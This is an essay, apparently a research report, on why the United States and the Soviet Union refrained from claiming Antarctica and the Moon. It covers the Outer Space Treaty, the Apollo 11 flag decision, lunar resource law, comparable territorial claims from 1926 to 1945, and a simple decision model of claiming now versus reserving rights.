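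**Avoiding an arms race.** Johnson said he wanted to prevent serious political conflicts over space, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, hoped the agreement would help settle conflicts on Earth. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Soviet Union had asked the United Nations in 1958 to ban military uses of space, but it tied the ban to the removal of foreign bases, and the United States would have given up far more under those terms.

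American officials told the Senate in the spring of 1967 that the treaty would do little to restrict the armed forces. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected American military work in space to increase, partly because the country would need more reconnaissance satellites to check on the Soviets. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that the Soviet Union might put a few nuclear weapons into orbit without the Americans knowing, but he did not think so few would be a serious threat. Two days before it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had successfully tested a missile that travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down on its target. The Johnson administration chose to treat this as outside the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

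The senators worried about Soviet cheating, inspection and spy satellites. Strom Thurmond said the treaty was only a scrap of paper to the Soviet Union. Buono's account of the hearings mentions no senator who minded losing a chance to own the Moon. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April. In 1960, by contrast, some senators had voted against the Antarctic Treaty because it brought no new territory.

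### A way to stop the other side, or a principle?

In *Astropolitik* (2002), the political scientist Everett Dolman argues that each power gave up its own claims in order to deny them to the other. Buono quotes him as calling the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. Dolman also describes the negotiations as a competition over "who could out-cooperate whom". McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* criticises the book's proposals for global security.

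Buono thinks this leaves out most of the history. Lawyers had argued for years that states should not carry empire and war into space. One of them, Andrew Haley, wanted a new kind of space law and told his colleagues to look again at "what happened to the Indians". In 1959 the American Bar Association resolved that no state should take exclusive possession of celestial bodies. Buono argues that lawyers like Haley were the largest intellectual influence on the treaty, and that the poorer countries made it more than a bargain between two rivals.

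The 1958 NSC paper is good evidence for Dolman's reading because it already discussed how to reject Soviet claims. The rush to negotiate the treaty in 1966 also supports him. His idea that the treaty checked Soviet expansion is weaker. The Soviets had disclaimed any territorial gain from Luna 2, accepted the UN resolutions while they were ahead in the space race, and proposed the broader of the two treaty drafts. American officials feared Soviet claims, but no known evidence shows that Moscow planned any.

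Buono is right that the ban on claims did not originate with the two governments in 1966, but the lawyers' influence was limited. In 1961 the New York lawyer William Hyman drafted a "Magna Carta of Space", which would have made celestial bodies the common property of all people and banned war in space forever. Governments did not adopt it. They accepted the ban on national ownership, the part of the lawyers' programme that required them to give up the least. The principle made the ban respectable, but the two powers also adopted it because it suited them.

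Another historian, Walter McDougall, doubts that there was much for a treaty to prevent. He wrote that the diplomats congratulated themselves as if, without one, there would have been squads of astronauts "armed with flags, ray guns, and theodolites". This is fair for the 1960s, since neither country could have occupied the Moon and neither is known to have planned to claim it. But the State Department did not want to wait until a country could occupy it. A country with people already on the Moon would have had something to lose by signing.

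## Why did Apollo 11 plant a flag without claiming the Moon?

When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969, the Outer Space Treaty had been in force for 21 months, and Article II barred the United States from claiming any part of the Moon. The treaty does not mention flags, but explorers had planted them for centuries to take possession of land, so NASA needed a way to mark an American achievement without seeming to claim territory.

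### The committee's choice

*Where No Flag Has Gone Before* (Platoff, 1993), a study written for NASA, reconstructs the decision from the agency's memos and from interviews with Jack Kinzler, the engineer who designed the flagpole. In his inaugural address in January 1969, President Richard Nixon said that countries should go to the new worlds together, "not as new worlds to be conquered". NASA officials noticed the tone, and some discussed sending a United Nations flag.

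On 25 February Thomas Paine, NASA's acting head, appointed a Committee on Symbolic Activities for the First Lunar Landing. The gesture it chose could not endanger the crew or interfere with the mission. It had to present the landing as a step forward for all mankind "that has been accomplished by the United States", without giving any impression that the country was "taking possession of the moon".

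The committee considered an American flag, a set of miniature flags of all nations, and a commemorative marker. It also considered turning one of the experiments, a sheet of foil on a pole that caught particles from the Sun, into a kind of flag. It recommended the American flag alone, with a plaque on the lunar module that read in part "We came in peace for all mankind". The first design for the plaque included an American flag, but NASA replaced it with pictures of the Earth's two hemispheres. The astronauts also carried small flags of the UN's member states in the lander and brought them home as gifts for heads of state.

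NASA decided on the flag and plaque so late that Kinzler had to take them to Florida on a chartered jet. Workers attached them to the spacecraft at four in the morning, when it was already on top of its rocket. The flag had cost $5.50. On the Moon, the astronauts could push the pole only six to nine inches into the ground, and the ceremony took ten minutes. Platoff found no formal protest from any other government, though a few writers regretted that there was no UN flag.

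### What Congress wanted

Members of Congress insisted that the flag be American. History News Network's *Fifty Years After the Moon Landing, Recalling One Small Misstep* quotes Representative Burt Talcott, who warned of "a great reduction in funds for NASA" if the agency used any other flag. Representative Richard Roudebush argued that "U.S. taxpayers paid for the trip."

On 10 June NASA told Congress that it would raise the American flag. The House passed the agency's funding bill the same day, with an amendment requiring NASA to do so. History News Network presents NASA's announcement as a response to pressure from Congress. Platoff is more cautious, and points out that the amendment did not affect Apollo 11. But her notes show that NASA was already writing to Roudebush about the matter on 8 April, six weeks after Paine appointed the committee. No law forced NASA to choose the American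 flag, but officials knew that choosing otherwise might have consequences for them.

*Public Law 91-119* (1969) authorised about $1.7 billion for Apollo and required astronauts on missions paid for entirely by the United States to plant its flag "and no other flag". The US Congress described this as "a symbolic gesture of national pride in achievement", which was "not to be construed as a declaration of national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". The bill became law on 18 November, four months after the Apollo 11 landing and a day before Apollo 12 reached the Moon.

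The first phrase was for Americans, who had paid for the programme and wanted the credit. The second was for foreign governments, which might otherwise have cited the flag as evidence of a claim. Congress seems to have cared more about the first. The rule on flags was so loose that it may not have covered Apollo, because other countries had contributed tracking stations and the Swiss had supplied the foil experiment. NASA's lawyer also reported that the members of Congress who settled the final text did not mean to require a flag on every landing.

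Congress's disclaimer is narrower than Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Congress denied making a claim of sovereignty, whereas Article II also rules out appropriation by use, occupation or any other means. The difference would matter for a base but hardly matters for a flag, since planting one doesn't occupy land.

### The flag and the Antarctic claim papers

Platoff compares the flag to those that climbers and explorers had left on Everest and at the Poles. The claim papers that American airmen dropped over Antarctica are a closer comparison. In both cases, Americans travelled a long way at public expense, left an object with national meaning where nobody lived, and went home.

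The legal difference came from the government's stated intent. The papers asserted that the land was American, while Congress stated in writing that the flag made no such claim. Under the test in the Greenland judgment, the papers were evidence of an intention to act as sovereign, but with very little authority behind it. The flag was evidence of neither intention nor authority once Congress had disclaimed it.

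The treaty would have made a claim unlawful whatever Congress said, but a treaty can end. Congress's 1969 disclaimer makes it much harder for a later government to use the six Apollo landings as the basis for a claim.

### Owning the ice but not the ground

The Apollo crews left within days, so the question of who controlled a landing site never came up. Governments now plan to stay, and they can get much of the benefit of owning land without claiming any.

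Under the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015), Americans can own what they mine in space. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Asteroid resource and space resource rights*, allows a citizen who recovers a space resource commercially to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, subject to the country's international obligations. The Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023) defines a space resource as any non-living resource in outer space, including water and minerals. The right applies only to what the miner has obtained, so a company would own the ice in its tank but not the ice still in the crater. Congress added a disclaimer of sovereignty, as it had in 1969.

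Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws, according to *The New Space Race*, an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center. NASA has also arranged to buy small amounts of lunar soil to build a legal record of such sales.

Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in October 2020, agree to tell others where they are working and to coordinate with them if their activities might interfere. The area where this applies is called a safety zone. Its size should fit the work, it should end when the work does, and the country that sets it up has to respect other countries' right of free access. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) counted 70 signatories in August. The Accords are not legally binding and do not amend the Outer Space Treaty, and China and Russia have not signed.

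A safety zone is more likely to cause disputes near the Moon's south pole, where good sites are scarce, than on an empty plain. A few ridges near the pole get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters so dark that ice can survive in them. The Belfer Center describes the region as a focal point of competition between the United States and China.

A nuclear reactor would make such a site more useful because it can run through the dark and the cold. It would also give its operator a good safety reason to keep others at a distance. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, ordered the agency to prepare a reactor for the Moon by 2030. He warned that if China and Russia put one there first, they could declare a zone around it that Americans would have to stay out of.

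| What an owner of land can do | What a state can do without a claim | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sell what comes out of the ground | Pass a law that gives its companies title to what they extract | Any right to the deposit itself |
| Keep others out | Announce a safety zone | Authority over foreigners who enter it |
| Hold the site for decades | Leave a base or reactor running there | Any right to the site once the equipment has gone |
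| Sell or lease the land | Nothing comparable | The whole right |

### Is that appropriation by another name?

The United States holds that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", in the words of Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, as quoted in The Space Review. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every state the freedom to use the Moon, and it is hard to use a mineral without taking it. Soviet whalers took whales from the Southern Ocean for years, and no one supposed that the Soviet Union owned the water. The United States brought home 382 kilograms of lunar rock and the Soviet Union about 300 grams, and both treated the samples as their own.

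The opposing view relies on the wider wording of Article II. If the drafters had wanted to ban only formal claims, they could have stopped at the word "sovereignty". On this view, a state that guarantees its companies title to the ice in a small crater has decided who gets part of the Moon, and owning the crater matters little once the ice is gone. Latecomers also have to avoid harmful interference with work already under way, which is one way the treaty may favour whoever arrives first, as Barentine and Venkatesan fear.

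Under the 1979 Moon Agreement, lunar resources are the "common heritage of mankind", but the agreement came into force in 1984 without the United States, the Soviet Union or China.

Both views are plausible, and which is better depends on how much of the resource there is. Lunar soil is practically unlimited, so the American reading is convincing for a company that takes a tonne of it, since this deprives nobody. It is less convincing for a ridge with near-constant light, where one reactor and its safety zone might take up all the useful ground for as long as the reactor ran. The word "inherently" in Section 10 allows for such cases because it implies that some extraction could amount to appropriation, but nobody has specified when it would.

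No court has the job of drawing that line, either. The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) reports that the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon told a Harvard symposium in October that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory. In practice, the first few states to build at the pole will probably set the rule by what they do and what the others tolerate.

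A government cannot avoid the ban by sending a company, because the treaty also covers private operators acting under a state's authority, as TIME points out. A Chinese inspector could visit an American ice mine under the treaty's provision for reciprocal visits, but would have no right to a share of the ice.

### The case for leaving the treaty

Some Americans would prefer to claim territory. *Space Law for a Space Republic*, an essay in The American Mind, which also published Ganley's proposal to claim Marie Byrd Land, urges the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty. It argues that the treaty prevents American sovereignty on the Moon without restraining China or Russia. If the United States left, it could claim territory there, lease mining rights much as it does on federal land, and build weapons to protect American operations.

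A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with only a year's notice. According to the essay, US courts are unlikely to block a withdrawal, since they did not stop President George W. Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The essay acknowledges that rivals might leave too, but predicts that countries with billions of dollars invested on the Moon would be reluctant to fight there.

The argument about mining has some force, because investors in a mine want secure rights to the deposit and the 2015 law protects only what has been extracted. But withdrawal would remove just one legal obstacle to title. The United States would still have to occupy the land effectively and persuade other states to accept its claim. China would be free to do the same, perhaps at the same pole.

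The evidence that rivals ignore the treaty is mixed. The essay mentions anti-satellite weapons and Chinese satellites that practise "dogfighting", neither of which the treaty bans. The Russian nuclear weapon that American intelligence warned of in 2024 would break the treaty if Russia put it in orbit. None of these is a claim to territory. The prediction about profit and peace is also doubtful. Britain, Argentina and Chile quarrelled for years over the Antarctic Peninsula when it was earning them almost nothing, and it is not obvious that they would have quarrelled less if it had had mines.

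### The official position, and who will land when

The Trump administration has not adopted the proposal, although the president has joked about the idea. On 6 September 2026 he posted a picture of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours". Milovanovic (2026), in *Trump claims the US owns the moon*, calls this the revival of an earlier US claim, but the United States never claimed the Moon. The Russian news site Infox noted that the post, which also showed an American flag, contained no legal decision. The joke still carried some risk, because a president can speak for the country and Ellsworth could not.

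Two months later Trump signed the White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), issued on 3 November. It proclaims that everything beyond Earth is "the province of all humans" and is open to a permanent American presence consistent with US law and "international obligations". Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, printed the full text and asked what it added to treaties that had covered the subject for decades.

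The declaration adds very little legally. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith (2026), for *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, that the phrase about all humans fits the 1967 treaty but does not make space a global commons in law. This is consistent with the American position on resources, which is that nobody owns the Moon and anyone may use it. The promise to respect international obligations is only as strong as the obligations themselves, and the United States would have fewer of them if it left the treaty.

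The United States expects to be back on the Moon first. Artemis III, due next summer, will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026). The first landing should follow on Artemis IV in early 2028. NASA will choose between the two landers after seeing test results, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). An order Trump signed in late 2025 calls for work on a permanent base to begin by 2030.

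China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (24 November 2026) describes the next steps as launch-site rehearsals with the new crew ship, Mengzhou, and then a test flight of the Long March-10 rocket. The crew ship and lander will launch on separate rockets and meet in lunar orbit. The Belfer Center estimates that China will have a lunar base in the mid-2030s.

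If both programmes keep to these dates, the Americans will have about two years on the Moon before the Chinese arrive, and longer before anyone else has a base. Both dates could slip. In Global Times' *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026), Wang Xiang, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, calls for a prolonged survey of the Moon before anyone uses its resources.

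## When did the same powers claim new territory, and what was different?

Between 1926 and 1945 the Soviet Union claimed the islands north of its Arctic coast, and the United States claimed three islands in the central Pacific and the minerals under a huge area of seabed. So neither government objected on principle to claiming empty land. A reason that actually explains their restraint in Antarctica should have been weak or missing in these places.

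### The Soviet Arctic, 1926

On 15 April 1926 the Soviet Union's Central Executive Committee proclaimed as Soviet territory all lands and islands between its northern coast and the North Pole, "both discovered and which may be discovered in the future". *The Russian Arctic Sectoral Concept* (Timtchenko, 1997) prints the decree in English. The sector ran from about 32° east to about 169° west, which is 159 of the 360 degrees around the Pole. The decree excluded only land that Moscow already recognised as foreign.

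Canada had moved first, in June 1925, when its interior minister claimed sovereignty up to the Pole and introduced a law that required scientists and explorers in the Northwest Territories to get permits. Timtchenko thinks both governments wanted to keep other states' science and business off the land near their coasts. V. L. Lakhtine, a Soviet lawyer, wrote in 1928 that the decree was meant to defend the northern coast and protect Soviet economic interests.

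Amundsen's preparations to fly over the Pole that spring may also have been a more immediate reason for the decree. *Polar Flight* (Press, 1926) carried a report from Riga that the decree was "apparently" connected with his expedition. This was only a correspondent's guess, but a government has little reason to claim undiscovered land unless it thinks someone else may soon discover it.

The Soviet Union had older grounds for a claim in the Arctic than in Antarctica, where the tsars had annexed nothing. The tsarist government declared islands off Siberia Russian in 1916, and the Soviet government repeated the declaration in 1924. Much of the effective occupation came after the 1926 decree. By 1935 the jurist E. B. Pashukanis could cite icebreaker voyages, a sea route along the Siberian coast, and stations and settlements on Franz Josef Land, Severnaya Zemlya and Wrangel Island. The United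 States did not recognise the sectors, but the Soviet claim lasted. Marine Link (2014) reported that President Vladimir Putin's decree defining the Russian Arctic still included the lands claimed in 1926.

The Soviet claim covered land but not water, although some Soviet lawyers wanted it to cover both. American warships entered the sector several times in the 1950s and 1960s. From 1937 Soviet scientists drifted on ice islands through the sectors of all the other Arctic states. So the Soviet Union got the islands it claimed without giving up its freedom to move around the Arctic Ocean, much as it later kept its freedom of movement in Antarctica by reserving its rights.

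Lakhtine justified the sector by arguing that the islands lay in the Soviet Union's "region of attraction", meaning close to its coast. That argument supported a Soviet claim to everything north of Siberia but to nothing at the South Pole. This helps explain why Soviet lawyers accepted sectors in the Arctic but rejected them in the Antarctic, where every sector belonged to another country.

### Three Pacific islands, 1935–36

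Howland, Baker and Jarvis are small islands near the equator, south of Hawaii. Two Americans claimed Howland for the United States in 1857 under the Guano Act, a law that let citizens take ownerless islands for their seabird droppings, which farmers used as fertiliser. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, miners removed 85,000 to 100,000 tons of guano from Howland, and after the mining ended hardly anyone went there until 1935.

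By then airlines wanted places to land between Hawaii and Australia. In March 1935 six graduates of the Kamehameha Schools in Hawaii boarded a US Coast Guard ship "in great secrecy", Morris writes in *Hawaiian Colonists on Jarvis, Howland, and Baker Islands*. They were to strengthen the American claim by living on the islands. They also recorded the weather and tides, and Pan American Airways received the weather reports. By February 1936 four young Hawaiians were living on each island, according to *Three Pacific Islands*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Kahanu counts more than 130 colonists up to 1942, including those on two islands that the United States settled later. Most of the colonists were Native Hawaiian.

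The US Commerce and Interior departments fought over who would run the islands. President Roosevelt placed all three under Interior's control on 13 May 1936 with *Executive Order 7368*. The department's administrator, Richard Black, had served under Byrd in Antarctica, according to TIGHAR's *The American Equatorial and Phoenix Islands*.

The British Foreign Office also privately thought that Britain's claim to Howland and Baker had rather more substance than the American one, and that its claim to Jarvis was reasonably certain. The Air Ministry wanted Britain to claim the islands of doubtful ownership before the Americans did. But when newspapers reported in October 1935 that the United States had annexed the three islands, the British government told its ambassador that it did not want to dispute their ownership. The following February, it said publicly that the title deeds "were never very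 clear", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Pacific Islands* (1936).

Some British ministers and officials did not accept this. In May the colonial secretary, J. H. Thomas, told the House of Commons that he did not think British sovereignty was in doubt, according to the newspaper report *Sovereignty Felt Not in Doubt*. Officials were still debating in December whether to send Washington a formal message, as the archive record *Summary of memoranda on Howland, Baker and Jarvis Pacific islands* (1936) shows. By then the Americans had the islands, where a dozen young men had established something close to the "actual settlement" that Hughes had demanded in 1924.

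Britain would not give up its claim to two nearby islands, Canton and Enderbury. In April 1939 the British and American governments agreed to administer them jointly, according to the State Department's *Conflicting American and British claims to various islands in the Pacific Ocean*. This joint administration, or condominium, came nine years before the State Department proposed a much larger one for Antarctica.

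The settlements were cheap. Morris counts 26 voyages to the islands from 1935 to 1948. The settlements were also defenceless, and the United States ended the colony in January 1942 after Japan attacked several American territories. It kept its title to the islands, though, and Howland is now a wildlife refuge.

### The seabed, 1945

On 28 September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the minerals of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to a coast, were "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control". He said that American experts believed many parts of the shelf held oil, and that extracting it was already practical or soon would be. The press report *Oil Under Sea* put the shelf's area at about 750,000 square miles, or 1.9 million square kilometres. That is larger than the unclaimed sector of Antarctica, and the United States sent nobody to settle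 it.

The government had prepared the claim carefully. In *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries*, Ickes (1945), the secretary of the interior, and the acting secretary of state asked Roosevelt to approve the policy and then consult six governments, including the Soviet Union's, before announcing it. Roosevelt approved it on 31 March, twelve days before he died.

In May 1945, Dooman told a Soviet diplomat, Anatoli Gromov, on behalf of the State Department that companies already had oil wells off California and in the Gulf of Mexico and could now drill in much deeper water (Dooman, 1945, *Memorandum of Conversation*). He said foreigners drilling offshore might drain oil from under American land, and Washington wanted some control over what they did so close to its coast. He said he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt a similar policy at the same time.

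American officials could invite the Soviet Union to match their claim to the continental shelf because each country had its own shelf, and a Soviet claim would take nothing from the United States. They never invited the Soviets to match an American claim in Antarctica. Britain did not object much to the shelf claim. Its suggested changes, which the U.S. State Department answered in July, concerned a companion policy on fishing.

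Truman claimed control of the resources but left the water above them as high seas, open to everyone's ships. He also avoided the word "sovereignty". The British asked why in August 1948, when the two governments were discussing a similar declaration for the Persian Gulf. *Memorandum of Conversation* (McEnerney, 1948) records that an American official conceded there was very little difference between sovereignty and "jurisdiction and control". But the State Department feared that if states claimed sovereignty over the seabed, they would go on to claim the fish and then the sea itself.

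Argentina, Chile, Peru, Costa Rica and Mexico had already declared sovereignty over both the continental shelf and the water above it, and the United States had complained to three of them. A State Department lawyer called some of these declarations "perversions of our doctrine". By making a limited claim, the United States had encouraged other countries to make larger ones, which threatened the freedom of its own ships.

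The space mining law of 2015 follows a similar formula, but Truman's claim went further, because it covered oil still in the ground.

### Five cases side by side

| Case | Use known at the time | Cost of holding it | Ability to keep rivals out | Likely reaction | Earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic lands, 1926: claimed | Coastal defence and economic development | Moderate: stations and icebreakers, built up over years | Fair: the islands lay off the Soviet coast | American non-recognition, but Canada had made a similar claim | Declarations of 1916 and 1924 |
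| Pacific islands, 1935–36: claimed | Airfields | Low: four men on each island | Good against British claims, poor against attack | Mild British objections | An American guano claim from 1857 |
| Continental shelf, 1945: resources claimed | Oil, with wells already working near the shore | Low: no settlement needed | Good: drillers needed help from the shore | Little protest, but larger claims by others | Support for free seas beyond three miles |
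| Antarctica, 1950s: not claimed | Science, with little or no economic value | High, with no clear limit | Poor: Soviet stations were already there | A possible Soviet claim and disputes with friendly states | Non-recognition since 1924 |
| Moon, 1960s: not claimed | Science and prestige | Far beyond either power's means | None | Hostility from the Soviet Union or the United States, and from new states | UN resolutions of 1961 and 1963 |

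The same governments claimed territory when it had a near-term use and they could hold it with little or no presence. In Antarctica and on the Moon, the uses were far off and the costs were high. In 1956 Eisenhower asked what he would get for his money, a question that would have been easy to answer for Howland Island or the Gulf of Mexico.

Americans claimed Howland for its guano and neglected it when the guano was gone. The government sent settlers when aircraft gave the island a new use. Howland is particularly useful evidence because its size and distance from the United States stayed the same, so they can't explain the changes in interest.

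Roosevelt took control of the Pacific islands in 1936, but three years later he had Byrd leave claim papers in Antarctica without announcing a claim. The legal doctrine he had inherited from Hughes was the same in both cases, but a ship could supply a few men on a Pacific island fairly easily, while a base in Antarctica needed an expedition through the ice.

Governments did not always need a near-term use for territory before deciding to claim it. The Soviet Union could not have known what undiscovered Arctic islands would be good for, and the National Security Council adopted a plan in 1957 to claim part of Antarctica without expecting any early profit. In both cases the government seems to have worried more about what a rival might do. Such a claim can cost very little at first if the government issues a decree and builds the stations later, as in the Arctic.

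Earlier commitments seem to have mattered less than how useful the territory was. The United States supported free seas beyond three miles from the coast, but when it wanted the oil farther out, it found wording that let it claim the oil and still support free seas. It might have found similar wording for Antarctica if there had been oil it could reach, since the State Department was ready in 1957 to give up its policy of not recognizing claims there.

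Another difference, not shown in the table, is how easily the powers could divide the territory. Each coastal state could take the seabed next to it, and each Arctic state could take the islands to its north. Dividing territory by proximity gave the main rivals something. No such rule was available for Antarctica, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a coast near it, or for the Moon, because no country is closer to one part of it than another.

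Five cases prove very little. The table has as many explanations as cases, and most of them predict the same outcomes, so the cases can't show which one mattered most. The cases are also not a random sample, since they were chosen for their outcomes. Only one of the three claims was Soviet. None of the five involved a place that was valuable, cheap to hold and wanted by a determined rival. The closest example is Canton and Enderbury, which the United States ended up sharing.

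Claiming land may also have become less acceptable over time, which could have contributed to the later restraint. All three claims came before the end of 1945, and both final decisions not to claim came after it, when empires were breaking up and the new United Nations had banned the use of force against other states' territory. But this change cannot explain why the United States held back in Antarctica in the 1930s, when it was still annexing islands, or why it planned an Antarctic claim in 1957.

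### Did the United States refuse land because of the people on it?

The political scientist Richard Maass gives a different reason for American restraint in *The Picky Eagle* (2020), which examines 23 opportunities for annexation between 1775 and 1898. He argues that leaders often turned down even profitable annexations because they did not want to make large foreign populations into citizens and were also reluctant to rule them indefinitely without giving them political rights.

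At a Cato Institute forum on the book, Maass (2020) contrasted this with the usual theory that great powers expand where conquest is profitable. In the War of 1812, most American leaders did not want Canada, largely because Quebec was French-speaking, Catholic and monarchist. In the 1840s American troops captured Mexico City, but the government kept only California, Texas and the thinly populated land between them, and left Mexico the populous south. The United States annexed Hawaii, whose population it thought small enough to Americanise. Senator Redfield Proctor wanted to help free Cuba from Spain but opposed annexing it because its people were of "foreign tongue and training".

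This theory cannot explain restraint over empty land. Antarctica and the Moon had no inhabitants who might have become voters, so the main deterrent in Maass's account was missing. If anything, his theory suggests that American leaders should have found such places unusually attractive. It fits the Pacific islands much better, since their only inhabitants were colonists the United States had brought from its own territory.

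Maass stops in 1898 and does not try to explain polar or space policy, so this limits his theory without refuting it. Where there is no population, ordinary questions of profit and cost remain, and they explain the five cases fairly well. His theory could still apply indirectly. Maass argues that once the United States had no attractive targets left, it turned against conquest in general, and leaders such as Woodrow Wilson wanted international law to forbid it. But a ban on conquest protects land that already belongs to someone, and whether it also covers unowned land is a separate question.

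### How far does the rule against conquest reach?

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, defines the norm as the principle that "force should not be used to alter interstate boundaries" and argues that respect for it has grown greatly since the Second World War. By his count, 16 of 18 territorial conflicts between 1918 and 1945 led to a redistribution of land, compared with only 12 of 40 between 1946 and 2000. Goettlich (2025) reproduces these figures in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*.

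Under this definition, the norm hardly applies to land that no state owns. Marie Byrd Land has no boundary between states, and a president could have claimed it in 1957 without using force. The same was true of the seabed in 1945. *The Prohibition of Annexations and The Foundations of Modern International Law* (Brunk and Hakimi, 2024) likewise links the ban on forcible annexation to settled borders.

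The norm against taking other states' land might have protected the parts of Antarctica that other countries had claimed. But it applied only to land whose owners the great powers recognised. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union recognised the Antarctic claims, so in their view there was no Australian or Norwegian land to take. Goettlich finds a similar limit in the nineteenth century. Between 1815 and 1914, European empires conquered no colonial territory from each other, but they seized land from people whose sovereignty they denied.

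The general reluctance to use force would probably have mattered more after an American claim than before one. It lay behind Dulles's argument in March 1958 about removing the Soviets. The record does not show him giving a legal reason, and the danger of fighting a nuclear power over a weather station would have been reason enough not to use force.

The norm may also be weaker than it appears, even between states. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses newer data and finds that attempts to seize parts of other countries remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. States now tend to take small areas, often with few people and no garrison, and hope the victim will not fight. Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains them, rather than an objection to changing borders. If so, empty land is the least protected, because taking it is least likely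 to start a war.

Altman's explanation also fits Antarctica only in part. An American claim to the whole continent, or an attempt to evict the Soviets, could have caused a serious confrontation. A claim to the unclaimed sector alone would have been much less risky, but the United States did not make that claim either.

Goettlich writes that many people now fear for the norm because of Russia's war in Ukraine and President Trump's threats to take over Greenland and the Panama Canal. He thinks states are more likely to change how they apply it than to abandon it. Even if the norm collapsed, that alone would not allow anyone to claim Antarctica or the Moon, because the bans on new claims there come from the two treaties.

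## When is it rational for the power that is ahead to hold back?

A simple model can show how a government should weigh one reason against another, which the five cases cannot. Suppose the leading power can reach territory that no one owns, but doesn't know whether the territory will ever be worth having. It can claim the territory now, or reserve its rights and decide when it knows more.

### Claiming now or reserving

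| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | What the whole territory is worth if it proves valuable (otherwise it is worth nothing) |
| p | The probability that it proves valuable |
| E | The cost of enforcing a claim |
| k | The cost of keeping up a presence while waiting |
| s1 | The share of the territory the power secures by claiming now |
| s2 | The share it can still secure by claiming later |

A power that claims now pays E whatever happens, and gains only if the territory proves valuable. On average its claim is worth:

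p·s1·V − E

A power that reserves its rights pays k in the meantime. It pays E only if the territory proves valuable and it goes on to claim. On average that is worth:

p(s2·V − E) − k

Reserving is therefore better than claiming when:

(1 − p)E > k + p(s1 − s2)V

The left side is the enforcement cost that the power can expect to save by not claiming land that turns out to be worthless. The right side is what the power can expect to lose by waiting, which is the cost of staying present plus the value lost by arriving late. The power can also walk away for a payoff of zero, so for reserving to be rational, it must also be worth more than zero.

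The figures below are illustrations, not estimates for any real place.

| | Illustration A: doubtful land, little lost by waiting | Illustration B: promising land, most of it lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 100 |
| p | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| E | 8 | 8 |
| k | 2 | 2 |
| s1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| s2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of claiming now | −3 | 73 |
| Value of reserving | 1.2 | −0.2 |

In illustration A, the leader saves 7.2 in enforcement by waiting and loses 3. In illustration B, it saves only 0.8 and loses 74, of which 72 is the share lost by arriving late.

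The two illustrations differ in both the probability and the shares. To isolate the effect of the shares, suppose the land in illustration A is still 90 per cent likely to be worthless, but the power would get nine-tenths of it by claiming now and only one-tenth by claiming later. Claiming is then worth 1 and reserving −1.8. The power should claim the land even though it is probably useless, because if it waits and the land proves valuable, it will get only a small share.

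With V, E and k unchanged, the loss of share that a power can accept and still do better by reserving than by claiming falls quickly as the land becomes more promising:

| Probability that the land proves valuable | Largest acceptable loss of share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 percentage points |
| 25% | 16 points |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 75% | None |

Above 75 per cent, claiming is better even if a latecomer would get the same share, because the expected saving on enforcement no longer covers the cost of staying present. At even odds, a government that trusts its rivals to stay away should wait, but a credible rumour of a rival claim could make claiming the better choice. The American draft of 1957 fits this pattern, since it provided for an immediate claim if the Soviet Union made one.

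The model leaves out interest and any income from the land in the meantime. Interest would favour waiting, since the power would pay for enforcement later, while early income would favour claiming.

### What it is worth to be able to decide later

The saving on the left side of the inequality comes from option value. Economists who study "real options" treat a chance to invest as similar to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset later at a fixed price. The standard textbook is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty*.

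*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300.

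But the firm can do better by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. That plan is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up a year's sales and has a 50% chance of building nothing. The freedom to wait is worth $86, the difference between this plan and building now. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

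The example depends on the firm being unable to get its money back if the price falls, and on the opportunity still being there a year later. Pindyck notes that waiting is worth less when a competitor may enter a market large enough for only one firm. Illustration B has the same problem. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off in which waiting brings a larger net benefit, but brings it later. For territory, a long delay can make the benefit smaller as well as later.

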